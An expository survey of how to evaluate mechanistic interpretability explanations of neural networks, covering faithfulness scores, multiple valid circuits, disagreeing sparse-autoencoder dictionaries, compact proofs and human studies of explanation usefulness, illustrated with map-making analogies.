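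Barez and colleagues recommend examining the inputs that an explanation handles badly. They also propose a score called behavioural coverage, the share of inputs on which intervening on the parts named in the explanation has at least a minimum effect. This distinguishes a part that matters slightly on every input from one that matters greatly on a few. But the score counts effects in either direction, so it includes inputs on which removing the part improves the answer.

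### Five scores instead of one

Barez and colleagues group these tests into a framework with five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it is about | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of interventions | Average error between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for | Loss recovery |
| Stability | Whether findings survive changes that should not matter | Agreement between runs with different random starting points |
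| Causal validity | Whether the named parts are responsible for the behaviour | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

Only the last dimension concerns legibility. Its main measure is how much more often people correctly predict what the model will do in new cases when they have the explanation. If they are right 70% of the time with it and 55% without it, the explanation raises their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Other measures are whether people fix more of the model's errors with the explanation, and whether different readers interpret it in the same way.

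Scoring human interpretability and attribution faithfulness separately matters because an average could hide a failure on one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a highlighting tool that helps people spot wrong answers without showing how the model reached them. The tool could score well on human interpretability, but it would fail a test of attribution faithfulness because removing the highlighted words would have no particular effect on the answer.

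Barez and colleagues argue that researchers often show that their explanations are understandable and informative but pay less attention to whether they match the network's mechanism, which rewards explanations that are "persuasive rather than faithful". They also criticise researchers for reporting carefully chosen examples and leaving out comparisons with simple alternatives, such as random activations.

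The charge is a general judgment that isn't based on a count of papers, and it fits some parts of the field better than others. Researchers who look for circuits commonly run interventions, as Ameisen and colleagues did on the original network. The charge seems fairer for the names researchers give features, which are often based on reading a few texts that strongly activate the feature, and for the published diagrams, whose faithfulness Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure.

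Barez and colleagues list several gaps in the framework. Other formulas might be equally reasonable, the thresholds for success have little theoretical basis, and running every test on a large model could take too much computation. Results also depend on the task, so a method that does well on recalling facts may do badly on reasoning. They say a strong method should do well on all five dimensions, but they don't say which of two explanations to prefer when one is more faithful and the other is easier to understand.

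### The most concise explanation that is faithful enough

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for choosing an explanation. The user sets a minimum level of faithfulness, and the best explanation is the least complex one that reaches it.

Their starting point is the principle of minimum description length, which measures an explanation by how many bits it takes to write down. A complete description of a model's behaviour then has two parts:

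$$\text{total length} = \underbrace{\text{length of the explanation}}_{\text{complexity}} + \underbrace{\text{length of the corrections}}_{\text{lack of faithfulness}}$$

The corrections are what someone would have to add to the explanation to reproduce the model's behaviour exactly. The usual method is to minimise the combined length of the explanation and its corrections. Suppose explanation A takes 100 bits and needs 50 bits of corrections, while explanation B takes 40 bits and needs 100. B has the lower total, 140 bits against 150, although it needs twice as many bits of corrections. If the user allows at most 60 bits of corrections, only A qualifies. A fixed limit would also stop the tourist-map program described earlier from putting buildings in the wrong order.

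Gauderis and colleagues also require more than correct outputs. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which means that the explanation and the model give the same answers, from explanatory faithfulness, which means that their intermediate steps match too. An explanation that describes a model as adding numbers column by column might always predict the right sum, even if the model works it out in some other way. To rule this out, they require that a reader be able to reconstruct what each part of the model does from the description of that part, to within a tolerance $\epsilon$:

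$$d(\text{part}, \text{reconstruction of the part}) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every part explained}$$

Because the limit applies to each part separately, a good description of one part cannot make up for a bad description of another. But this does not solve the problem of the bad tenth of inputs, because the user chooses how to measure the distance $d$, and if it is an average over ordinary text, rare inputs will hardly affect it. Gauderis and colleagues present this freedom as an advantage, since users can demand accuracy where it matters to them and accept approximation elsewhere. Tourist maps similarly show the centre in detail and compress the suburbs, but visitors know in advance which streets they plan to walk, while the users of a language model may send it almost anything.

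Small errors in the parts can also compound. Gauderis and colleagues say that reconstructing every part necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole, but this is guaranteed only if the reconstructions are exact. If an explanation describes ten successive steps and overstates the result of each by 2%, its final result will be about 22% too high. The whole explanation therefore needs its own test, even if each part has passed.

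The other difficulty is that a concise description isn't necessarily legible. A list of coordinates can take less space than a map of the same town and be far harder to use. Gauderis and colleagues therefore divide complexity into two quantities. The first is the length of the description of the parts and their connections, which a computer can calculate. The second is the effort a person needs to understand them. Under their "parsimony criterion", rewriting a model in a more compact form improves the explanation only if it reduces the description length by at least as much as it increases the effort. For example, a new set of features that shortens the description by 500 bits but takes 700 more bits to explain to a person would make the explanation worse.

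Nobody has a general way to measure that effort, because it depends on what the reader already knows and wants to find out. Gauderis and colleagues suggest favouring forms that researchers expect to be readable, such as those with few active parts. They draw on a conjecture that people can understand most of an intelligent system's important behaviour, although their mathematical results don't depend on it. If the expectation is wrong, the procedure could pick a short, faithful explanation that hardly anyone can follow.

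## What does a network lack that surveyed land has?

One objection to comparing explanations with pictorial maps is that people can check a map against a survey. Patterson could work out that Berann had rotated the Tetons by 55 degrees because the US government had surveyed Wyoming. Nobody has surveyed the inside of a language model, so according to this objection, nobody can tell how much an explanation distorts it.

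### A network is easier to measure than land

Taken literally, the objection is wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know a network's weights in advance, observe its behaviour exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly. They can also change any activation, at any point, by any amount. A surveyor with the same powers could remove a hill, see where the river went, and put the hill back. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, add that researchers can record everything that happens during training too. They conclude that the obstacle to a theory of these systems is complexity, since nothing about them is hidden. (This applies only to people who have the weights, which the makers of most leading commercial models keep to themselves.)

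Researchers have excellent measurements of a network, but no agreed list of things to locate in it and no assurance that each has one correct location. A surveyor can locate a church tower because people agree beforehand that there is a tower, they know it when they see it, and it stands in one place. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the variables in a model's computation are generally neither its neurons nor its weights, but "unseen entities" that researchers have to posit, as physicists posited subatomic particles. Even a complete record of the network is therefore not a survey. Simon and colleagues remark that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world, and of little use.

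Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is only one correct description of a model's behaviour, an idealised account in terms of the structures the model has learned, which they call the ur-explanation. If they are right, an explanation has something to be faithful to, just as Everest had a height before anyone measured it. But researchers can judge an explanation only by the tests they can run. The problem of identifiability is whether only one explanation passes those tests or several incompatible ones do.

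### One small network, 45,543 explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, meaning it outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

A network can compute XOR in several ways. It can check whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and answer yes if at least one is on but not both. Or it can check whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is, and answer yes if either is true. Both methods always give the same answers through different steps, so an explanation has to specify which steps the network takes.

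The researchers first looked for circuits by testing every possible set of connected parts of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to label every neuron in each circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activations. On average, a circuit allowed about 536 complete sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

A neuron can take more than one label because its activation often has more than two possible values. Suppose it adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher counts both 1 and 2 as on, the neuron detects that at least one input is on. If only 2 counts as on, it detects that both are. The labels of later neurons have to fit this choice. This rules out some combinations of labels, but hundreds remained in the average circuit.

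Méloux and colleagues next started from two algorithms for computing XOR and searched the network for groups of neurons that behaved like the steps of each. They tested candidates with interchange interventions, which copy activations from one input to another, and found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. Two different algorithms therefore passed the test in the same network, even though interventions are supposed to separate real mechanisms from coincidences.

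The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer rival explanations. But a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

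The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference many readers would not care about. But the finding that two different algorithms passed the same test doesn't depend on this definition. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation either. Nobody can repeat the full count on a large language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at that scale, but say that someone would have to show why.

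### A translation flexible enough to fit anything

When cartographers compare an old map with a modern one, the basic fit lets them only shift, rotate and rescale the old map. This restriction makes the residuals, the distances left between matched points, meaningful. If cartographers could also bend the old map freely, they could make a plan of Venice fit a plan of Vienna, with every chosen pair of points matching exactly.

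Researchers face the same choice when they test whether a network carries out an algorithm. They need a rule that translates activations into the algorithm's variables, and they usually require it to be linear, so that each variable corresponds to certain directions in the space of activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement and proves that, under certain assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, there is a translation that makes the two fit.

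The most important assumption is that each layer's activations still determine what the input was. A powerful enough translation can then recover the input, work out what the algorithm would do with it, and pick activations that lead the network to the right output. The translation does the work, and the network gets the credit. (The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.)

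The experiments went further than the proof. One task was to complete sentences such as "Ada and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a coin to", where the answer is "Ada". Sutter and colleagues trained flexible translations between a simple algorithm for this task and several small language models, then tested them on new examples. The match was perfect even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With translations this flexible, a perfect match therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the algorithm.

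Linear translations were a better test. They came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, which suggests that they detect something real. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, which a linear test would miss, and the researchers see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. In practice, even flexible translations do not fit everything. On a task about comparing inputs, accuracy for one algorithm never got much above 50%, probably because the translation was still too weak.

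Later work has not resolved this difficulty. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions does not show where in the network each variable is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows that several translations can fit, and compresses circuits into simpler representations so that researchers can compare them.

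### Dictionaries that disagree

If features were landmarks, two dictionaries of features for the same network should contain mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of a small language model. Both received the same text in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights.

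The researchers paired the features of one dictionary with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a pair as the same feature if the cosine was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that writes it back. That allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, but only 42% of the features passed. In a larger dictionary for Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% passed.

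The unmatched features could be real ones that the other dictionary missed, just as an incomplete atlas leaves out real places. Many are easy to interpret, including one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. But if incompleteness were the whole explanation, training more dictionaries should eventually turn up the missing features. Paulo and Belrose trained nine and found that about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. The trend suggested that some would stay unmatched no matter how many more they trained. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of the features a model really uses.

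The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders with an older kind of sparsity penalty overlapped more. Earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had found that over 90% of features recurred. But agreement can come from a shared bias, just as two maps can contain the same copied error. A dictionary can also work well without being reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

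### Are neurons the landmarks?

Everyone who examines a network finds the same neurons, which gives neurons one clear advantage over learned features. Anthropic (2023) had still moved away from them because it judged that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". The dispute over this judgment in late 2026 was partly about evidence and partly about what counts as one thing.

Cammarata's new evidence includes a retrained version of InceptionV1, the image model that was the source of several famous confusing neurons. In the original, he and his colleagues could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer. After he updated the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, 99–100% were easy to interpret. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that spread from one feature to neighbouring ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy",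 and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Someone who knows this history can call it one job with offshoots, while someone who sees only the final neuron may count two. Cammarata says that his 90% estimate depends on how many weak activations to include and on what counts as "one thing", and that readers should take it as a rough indication.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that makes "John" more likely both in a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate the neuron cover two unrelated topics, but its effect on the output is the same for both. Shone and Dunlap look at outputs as well as inputs, which may be partly why they find so few neurons that mix concepts.

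Testing how well a description predicts a neuron's activations is a way around this argument. Tigges and colleagues gave written descriptions of neurons to another model, which was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text, a fairly easy task. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

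Neurons are also useful in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) draws attention to the choice of prompts in such tests, because the field set out to explain and predict what models do in unexpected situations.

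If Cammarata is right, researchers can avoid the disagreement between dictionaries by not using dictionaries, but they would still have to choose between circuits. The XOR network had only six hidden neurons, which anyone could list, and the 85 circuits were all made of those neurons. Similarly, two people can agree on every town in a region and disagree about which roads carry the traffic. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that the field needs "a clearer ontology of computation in neural networks", meaning a better account of what kinds of things there are to find.

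### Faithfulness scores and survey datums

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested whether a faithfulness score can settle which circuit is right. They used the most studied circuit in any language model, which other researchers had found in GPT-2 for the "Ada and Ben" task. The score compares how strongly the circuit favors the right name over the wrong one with how strongly the full model does. The researchers who found the circuit had reported a score of 87%.

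Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit again with small changes to the method, such as ablating connections instead of whole components, or replacing activations with those from another prompt instead of an average. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit put the wrong name ahead.

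Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the preferences first gives a score of 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The percentages for real prompts varied far more, with a few in the tens of thousands, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

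Surveys rest on conventions too. Coordinates mean little without a datum, the model of the Earth's shape and position from which surveyors measure. At Greenwich, a satellite receiver places zero longitude about 100 metres east of the historic line because it uses a different datum. German and Swiss heights also differ, by 27 centimetres, because the two countries measure from different sea levels. Engineers building a bridge across the Rhine at Laufenburg knew this but made the correction in the wrong direction, so the two sides differed in height by 54 centimetres.

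The engineers could work out what had gone wrong because the difference between the two systems is a known number. Surveyors publish formulas for converting between datums, and changing datum hardly affects the distance between two churches or which side of the river they are on. No formula converts a score from one ablation method into a score from another, because the methods measure different things. If researchers replace activations with their average over similar prompts, they keep what the prompts have in common, such as the information that a name comes next. Setting the activations to zero removes that information as well. The first method therefore tests how the model selects between the names, and the second also tests how it predicts that a name comes next.

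Miller and colleagues don't say that one of these is correct, but they want researchers to state which task the circuit is supposed to perform. This would remove part of the disagreement, but results would still vary between prompts, and researchers would still have to choose which average to report. Since 2024, researchers have proposed broader standards, including the five dimensions of Barez and colleagues. Their survey still has a section on the identifiability of features and lists "Interpretation vs. Truth" as an open problem.

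### Passing on familiar data and failing on new data

An earlier result shows why it matters that several explanations can pass the same test. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on strings of brackets such as "([])[]". The strings used 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the models had to predict the right closing bracket.

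The researchers then simplified each model by compressing the numbers that control its attention to a few dimensions. With only four dimensions, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often gave different answers, so anyone who studied it would have underestimated the original.

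Another simplification, which made the model attend to a single earlier bracket at each step, would instead have led people to overestimate the model. It matched the original well until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those deeper brackets, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. Friedman and colleagues also trained models to predict the next character in Java code, and simplified versions of these models were less faithful on other programming languages.

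Someone who has surveyed two corners of a field can usually guess the height of the ground between them, because most ground changes gradually. A language model may handle two similar prompts by different mechanisms, so an explanation's good score on one is weaker evidence that it fits the other. The replacement models of 2025 use the same strategy as these experiments on a far larger scale. In 2026, Barez and colleagues listed "The Proxy Fidelity Problem" among the field's open problems.

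### Networks with a known answer

Surveyors check their instruments on baselines of known length. Researchers can similarly check their methods on networks built to carry out a known algorithm. Tracr, a tool from 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a tiny language model without training. Researchers can then see whether a method for finding circuits recovers the program.

When other researchers tried three such methods on Tracr models, none fully recovered the known circuit. Miller and colleagues found that this was because the known circuit was based on a different test from the one the methods used. One of the models outputs, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with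 the one from another text changes nothing, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under the first test. The known circuit was based on the first test, and the methods used the second. When Miller and colleagues applied the same test to both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

This is good evidence for the methods, at least on tiny models. It also shows that identifying a network's circuit requires specifying the task, even for someone who knows the network's program line by line.

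Weights written by a program may look quite unlike weights learned in training. *InterpBench* (2024), by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, reduces this difference with a collection of networks trained to carry out chosen algorithms in chosen parts and to keep the other parts from affecting the output. A method that fails on these networks probably deserves little trust elsewhere. Success is harder to interpret, because every network in the collection was deliberately trained to contain a tidy algorithm. A large language model might instead answer a question with dozens of overlapping rules of thumb, and a method that is good at finding tidy algorithms could report one anyway.

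### Proofs that don't need a unique explanation

Another substitute is to use an explanation to prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of each of 151 small models trained to pick the largest number in a list.

One way to prove such a claim is to try every possible list. If a list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible lists. Trying them all gives the model's exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. An explanation can make the proof shorter. If the model works by attending to the largest number and copying it, the proof might check how the model treats each pair of numbers, of which there are only 4,096, and assume the worst about everything else. Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross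 and colleagues tried, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave higher guaranteed accuracy.

In this approach, a bad explanation leads to a weak guarantee or a failed proof, but it can't lead to a false guarantee. Two incompatible explanations can both lead to valid proofs, so the approach avoids the problem of identifiability, but a valid proof doesn't show which explanation is right.

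The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Suppose a proof ignores 100 minor contributions to an answer, each between −0.05 and 0.05. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel and typically change the result by less than 0.5. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and change the result by 5. If the right answer leads the next best by 2, the proof fails, even though the model would almost never make a mistake.

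A proof also needs an exact statement of what the model should do. That is easy to write for finding the largest number in a list, but much harder for most of what people want from a language model, such as refusing dangerous requests.

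## Do people understand a model better from a simpler explanation?

A proof can use an explanation that no person would find helpful, but most explanations of networks are meant for people. Researchers can test whether people learn anything from them, although such tests are expensive and fairly rare. The best-controlled tests use systems far simpler than a language model, so that the researchers know the right explanation.

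### How much error can readers tolerate?

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, recruited 200 graduates online and showed them jagged curves, each with one stretch highlighted. They told participants that an AI sorted the curves into two classes and that the highlighting marked the part that affected its decisions. Curves in one class had an extra peak in that part, and curves in the other had an extra valley. The rest of each curve had random peaks and valleys that were just as large, so people needed the highlighting to know where to look. The researchers produced both the decisions and the highlighting themselves instead of using a real AI, which let them set the accuracy of the explanation exactly.

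One group saw highlighting in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers slid it sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 new ones without feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Share of highlighting in the right place | Average share of correct predictions | People who could state the rule |
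|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The last two groups did clearly worse than the first, by 0.76 and 0.87 standard deviations. The data are consistent with a difference between the first two groups of anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2.

Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which an explanation stops helping. A steady decline fits the average scores about as well. They fell by 6.6 points at the first step, 8.1 at the second and only 1.9 at the third, but by then they were so close to chance that they could hardly fall further.

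Even with the correct explanation, only 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 80% of the test curves correctly, and many others stayed near chance. When 70% or 55% of the highlighting was in the right place, nobody got more than 75% right. The experiment had no group without highlighting, so it does not show whether the worst explanations misled people or just failed to help them.

### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

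Moving the highlighting makes an explanation false, but many simplifications in an attribution graph leave things out instead, which may affect readers differently. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied the soundness and completeness of explanations separately. They call an explanation sound if what it includes is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system.

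The study's 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to songs chosen by a music recommender. The recommender found 15 people with similar taste among about 200,000 listeners and selected artists based on what those people listened to. It then chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on properties such as loudness and tempo. Participants received explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the recommender had picked it.

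| Version | Explanation of the choice of song | Other information | Participants' understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the real trees | All 15 listeners, a flow chart and the program's confidence | Three of the four highest scores |
| Complete but less sound | One rule about a single property | The same | Second-highest average |
| Sound but less complete | A sample of the real trees | Five listeners | Among the lowest scores |
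| Medium on both | One simplified tree | Ten listeners and the program's confidence | Mostly low scores |

The single rule and the simplified tree came from smaller models that the researchers had trained to imitate the recommender, which is also how a replacement model works.

The researchers had expected the medium version to do best and the fullest one to overwhelm people. They concluded that completeness matters more than soundness, but with only four or five people per version and no reported significance tests, the evidence is weak. The fullest version also did better than the one that was complete but less sound, so soundness may have helped when the explanation was complete.

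In this small study, every participant at some point credited the recommender with information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although they all had a complete list of its inputs. People also noticed that something was wrong with the one-rule explanation but couldn't say what. It got the three lowest trust ratings, and one participant complained that it kept coming back to loudness. But those who saw it rated it as slightly more sound than complete, when it was actually more complete than sound.

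### Easier to predict, harder to correct

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a formula. Its simple version, in dollars, was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

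A longer version of the formula used six more properties, such as the maintenance fee, and predicted the same rounded prices for the flats in the experiment. Some participants saw how the formula calculated each price, and others saw only the price. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the formula would predict for each flat, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

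A visible formula is a perfectly faithful explanation because it is the whole model. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula guessed its predictions better than the other groups did. The reported test statistics imply a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. But people who saw the long formula guessed its predictions worse than every other group did, including those who saw no formula.

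Understanding the short formula did not make people use it better. They followed its predictions no more closely than other participants followed those of the hidden long formula, although on average they would have made smaller errors by accepting the predicted price.

Seeing the formula also didn't help people catch its mistakes. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the flat's size. It predicts $1.516 million for a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, compared with $816,000 for the same flat with one bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The difference was modest, roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which used lower prices.

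In the third experiment, participants priced every flat themselves before they saw the formula, and the disadvantage disappeared. It came back in the fourth, except among people warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible numbers drew attention away from the flat. Passengers in Guo's Underground study may have made a related mistake when they relied on the lengths drawn on the map.

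The formula did help the researchers find the fault, though. While the participants were trying to estimate prices, the researchers were looking for a weakness, and they chose those flats because they could see that the large weight on bathrooms would produce bad predictions.

The results of the two studies seem to conflict on whether more detail helps. The music listeners did best with the fullest explanation, while the people pricing flats did worst with the longest formula. The flat-pricing study had far more participants. But the music listeners had sessions of up to two hours with a researcher who kept asking them for reasons, so they had more cause to study the explanation. An engineer who investigates a model for weeks is probably more like them than like someone paid $2.50 to price flats online.

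### More confident, hardly more accurate

Language models usually explain their answers in prose. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether these explanations help people predict a model's other answers. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The volunteers then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

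With the explanation, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be due to chance. Because the explanation always came second, some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the same question twice.

Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. They misled people when a vivid detail seemed to answer the new question but didn't. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

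GPT-4 wrote these explanations without access to measurements of its own activations, so the result is weak evidence of how faithful descriptions of internals are, but it is more relevant to how people read them. Natural language autoencoders also describe a model's internal state in what Šekrst and Geld call "fluent English", and readers may find these descriptions just as persuasive.

### Two convincing explanations that were wrong

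Two older cases show why researchers stopped accepting explanations just because they looked right. The first is saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. Researchers often make them by calculating how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. Madsen and colleagues illustrate why people wanted such tools with a hiring program whose explanation shows that the word "Woman", in the name of a chess club on someone's CV, affected its recommendation. Standard tests for bias would miss this unless somebody had thought to look for it.

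In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys a network's ability to recognise images, so a map that explains how the network recognises a bird should change completely. Some kinds of map did change, but those from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the later layers were random.

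These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without learning anything. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", so people had no reason to doubt the maps. The maps were like the stock views that early publishers sold as pictures of several different cities.

The second case is about naming neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They collected the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for a shared theme. They often found a clear one within a single dataset, but the same neuron seemed to have a different meaning when they used another dataset.

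One cause was that each dataset contained only a narrow range of sentences. Suppose a neuron responds to sports results, song titles and many other things. In a collection of news reports, its ten strongest examples might all be football scores, so a reader would call it a football neuron. That name would fit all ten examples but would be wrong about the neuron, because it leaves out the other things the neuron responds to. Reading more examples from the same collection would only make the reader more confident in the name. A stricter check is to use the name to predict the neuron's activations on varied text, as Tigges and colleagues did in 2026 with their descriptions of neurons.

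### Why satisfaction is a weak test

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people whether they like it. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool for browsing a model's features. Its developers piloted the tool with the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about how easy software is to use. The answers can show that a menu is confusing, but people may find a tool easy to use and still draw false conclusions from it.

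Baer and colleagues also asked their participants how helpful, complete and understandable the explanations were. The five ratings correlated well with each other (0.65 to 0.83), but none correlated above 0.24 with how well people predicted the AI. In the two groups that did barely better than guessing, 40% and 37% said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with correct explanations.

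Ratings correlated somewhat with performance when the explanation was fully correct, but mainly among people who already predicted well. Among the others, the correlation was close to zero, so ratings were least informative about the readers who most needed help. Outside such an experiment, nobody knows in advance whether the explanation is correct.

Predicting new cases is harder to do without having learned something. But the test is not very informative unless it includes a comparison with people who have no explanation, as the explanation-utility score does, and uses suitable cases. In Hong and Roth's study, people without an explanation were right 82% of the time when the new question changed only a word such as "all" to "some", since repeating GPT-4's first answer often worked. They were right 36% of the time when the new question overturned an assumption in the original. Using only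 the first kind of question would have left little room for any explanation to improve accuracy.

Someone can also predict well for the wrong reason. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, nine of the 23 people who did best with correct highlighting described the wrong rule, and two described none. Some may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words.

Researchers who study networks face the same difficulty. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that certain attention heads in small models usually indicated which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar strings of brackets. In one version of the experiment, removing such structures left the models' behaviour on those strings unchanged, so the heads could help predict what a model would do even where they didn't cause it. Prediction is therefore a better test of an explanation than people's satisfaction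 with it, but showing that an explanation is faithful still requires intervening on the model.

### Finding faults

Safety researchers often want an explanation to find out why a model went wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits account for the mistakes that models naturally make. The circuits found by hand, and most of those found by automatic methods, preserved the models' correct behaviour much better than their errors.

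Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 sums right, and a circuit for addition gets all 100 right. The circuit contains nothing that could explain the model's ten mistakes, even though it seems faithful because it agrees with the model on 90% of the sums. An engineer could not find the fault by reading the circuit, however clear the diagram is. In this respect, the circuit is less useful than the formula for flats, which included the flaw.

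Barez and colleagues suggest testing this directly by timing readers as they identify the causes of a model's errors with and without the explanation. But experts on neural networks may find an explanation clear when a doctor or a lawyer does not, or the reverse.

Human tests of individual features are slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people marked where in images they expected two features of an image model to be active. The task took 25 minutes on average, even though the features responded to bare branches and water, which are easy to recognise. At that rate, one person would need about 21 hours to assess 100 features, and the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

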